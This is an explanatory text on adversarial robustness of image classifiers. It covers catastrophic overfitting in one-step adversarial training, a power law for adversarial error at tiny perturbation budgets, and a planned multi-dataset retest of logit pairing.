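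PGD training takes a lot of compute because every attack step needs another pass through the network. Training with the one-step fast gradient sign method takes much less, but it can lead to catastrophic overfitting, where robust accuracy rises at first, then drops to about zero within a few training iterations. Accuracy against the one-step attack goes up during the drop, so a researcher who tests only with that attack sees an improvement.

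The one-step attack treats the loss as linear between the original image and the edge of the budget. When training fails, the loss becomes sharply curved, so the single step produces a harmless change even though PGD can still find a damaging one nearby. Training then continues on attacks that no longer improve the network's robustness.

The budget matters a great deal. Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with one-step attacks. Training survived at 2/255, 4/255 and 6/255 but failed at 8/255. They then made it fail at 4/255 and 6/255 by changing only the images. To each image x with label y, they added a faint pattern v(y) that was the same for every image in the class:

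$$\tilde x = x+\beta\,v(y)$$

Each pattern consists of broad patches of +1 and −1, and β sets its strength. The outcome depended on how β compared with the budget ε:

- When β was much smaller than ε, the network ignored the patterns and robust accuracy was about the same as on ordinary CIFAR-10.
- When β was much larger, the patterns alone were enough for robust classification, and robust accuracy was high.
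- When β was close to ε, training failed and robust accuracy fell to zero.

In the third case, β = 8/255 and ε = 6/255, so an attacker can weaken a pattern from eight brightness levels to two, and the photograph's own light and dark areas can easily hide what remains. A robust network therefore has to use the photograph as well as the pattern, while a network facing no attack can classify every image from the pattern alone.

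Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested what the networks had learned on ordinary images and on images carrying another class's pattern. PGD-trained networks used both the photograph and the pattern, while ordinary networks used only the pattern. The one-step network used both until about the eighth pass over the data, when it failed and began using only the pattern. They conclude that catastrophic overfitting is a shortcut, because curving the loss makes the training attack ineffective and allows the network to return to the easy feature.

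The same failure occurred on CIFAR-100, SVHN, Tiny ImageNet and a hundred-class subset of ImageNet, and also with a larger network and with ℓ2 attacks, so the mechanism isn't specific to CIFAR-10. But the added patterns match the labels perfectly, which natural features rarely do. The experiments therefore show that such a feature can cause the failure, but not that one causes it on unaltered CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255.

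A perturbation budget that is safe on one dataset may not be safe on another. One-step training that is stable at 6/255 on CIFAR-10 could fail at 4/255 on images with a faint mark that reveals the class. Attack settings and training time matter too. When Rice and colleagues ran a long training schedule at 8/255 with a randomly started one-step attack, a step size of 10/255 eventually led to catastrophic overfitting. A step size of 7/255 avoided it, though ordinary robust overfitting still caused a loss of 6.1 points.

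Running PGD on a batch of training images reveals catastrophic overfitting, because the network fails on those as well as on held-out images. Robust overfitting shows up only on held-out images.

### A power law for very small attacks

One regularity does seem to hold across datasets. Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*, measured adversarial error, the clean accuracy minus the accuracy under attack, at very small budgets. It followed a power law:

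$$\text{adversarial error}\approx A\,\varepsilon^{B}$$

For the fast gradient sign method and PGD, the exponent B was between 0.9 and 1.3 on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. An exponent near 1 means that doubling the budget roughly doubles the error. The models ranged from a linear classifier to the best ImageNet networks of the time. Even a network that had memorized MNIST digits with shuffled labels had an exponent of 1.2.

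The explanation starts from the margin, Δ, the gap between a network's highest logit and its second highest. A small attack closes this gap at a roughly constant rate k per unit of budget, so it succeeds when Δ is less than kε. Cubuk and colleagues replaced the rate for each image with an average, which makes the error the share of images with margins below kε:

$$P(\Delta\le k\varepsilon)\approx C\,k\,\varepsilon$$

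C is the density of margins near zero. If 2% of images have margins below 0.1 and the density is steady, about 4% have margins below 0.2, so the error grows linearly. Cubuk and colleagues showed that the density is steady near zero if the logits are independent draws from the same distribution. Real logits aren't independent, but margins from trained networks had nearly the same distribution near zero as margins from 5 million sets of random logits. The law covers random data in this sense.

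The argument requires an attack that pushes the image towards the second most likely class. Attacks aimed at the least likely class had exponents between 1.8 and 2.5.

The law also holds only for tiny perturbation budgets: below 0.2/255 on ImageNet, a twentieth of the customary budget, and up to about 1/255 on CIFAR-10. At 0.2/255, the ImageNet networks already had adversarial errors of 10% to 25%. If error kept growing linearly, it would reach at least 200% at 4/255, so the law has to break down well before then. The ranking of networks can also change with the budget. At 0.2/255, an ordinary NASNet-A had a lower adversarial error than two networks adversarially trained with one-step attacks, even though that training helped against larger attacks.

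The power law does not establish Cubuk and colleagues' conclusion that adversarial examples are common because so many images have small margins, and not because images have many dimensions. It explains why the exponent is close to 1, but the amount of error also depends on k, the rate at which an attack shrinks the margin, which could well depend on the dimension, the training method or the images. Two datasets can have the same exponent and differ a hundredfold in A. The law probably carries over to other datasets so well because it assumes very little about the data, which also makes it a poor guide to which dataset will be hard to defend.

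### A worked retest

The MNIST result for logit pairing is worth retesting on photographs. A network trained with pairing and no adversarial training of the labels kept 88.9% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.3, compared with 88.0% for adversarial training. The retest should check whether pairing still gives at least as much robustness as adversarial training, using a margin fixed in advance, say 3 points. With 10,000 test images and a robust accuracy near 50%, sampling error is about ±1 point for each network, so a 3-point difference would be hard to attribute to the choice of test images.

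| Dataset | Purpose | Training budget, ℓ∞ | Test budgets, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | reproduce the original result | 0.3 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | photographs, still ten classes | 8/255 | 2/255, 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 |
| CIFAR-100 | same image size, finer labels | 8/255 | 2/255, 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 |
| ImageNet | larger images, a thousand classes | 4/255 | 1/255, 2/255, 4/255, 6/255 |

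The test budgets go slightly past the training budget because a defence can collapse just beyond it, as adversarial training did on MNIST.

On each dataset, the researcher trains the same architecture with ordinary training, PGD adversarial training and pairing, giving each method at least three random starts and equal tuning effort. MNIST also needs an ordinarily trained network with thresholded inputs. All training attacks should be untargeted, so that any wrong label counts as a success, which removes the doubt about the Tiny ImageNet result. The researcher uses a validation set separate from the test images to decide when to stop each run, and also records robust accuracy at the end of training.

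The first attack is AutoAttack, run on all the test images for the smaller datasets and on 5,000 for ImageNet. The second is PGD, run with several step sizes and with more steps and restarts until accuracy stops falling. Mosbach and colleagues' settings of 400 steps and 100 restarts are a reasonable starting point for photographs. The last is a gradient-free attack with many restarts.

Athalye and colleagues list several warning signs that are easy to check. One-step attacks should not beat PGD, random changes should not succeed where PGD fails, and accuracy should reach zero when the perturbation budget is unlimited. RobustBench's software also warns users when the gradient-free Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks.

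If pairing trails adversarial training by more than 3 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in every run, the MNIST finding does not carry over to photographs. If pairing keeps up on CIFAR-10 but trails on CIFAR-100, the likely reason is finer labels or fewer images per class, and a CIFAR-10 subset with 500 images per class can help separate the two. If it trails only on ImageNet, the finding holds for small photographs but not in general. A lead that exists only at the end of training also counts against the finding, because the baseline may have overfitted.

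Some retest results would be inconclusive. If the researcher can't reproduce the MNIST result, the new implementation may be faulty, so the photograph results can't yet be attributed to the dataset. If accuracy is still falling when the researcher runs out of restarts, the measured accuracy is only a loose upper bound on robust accuracy, and even a high value can't support the claim.
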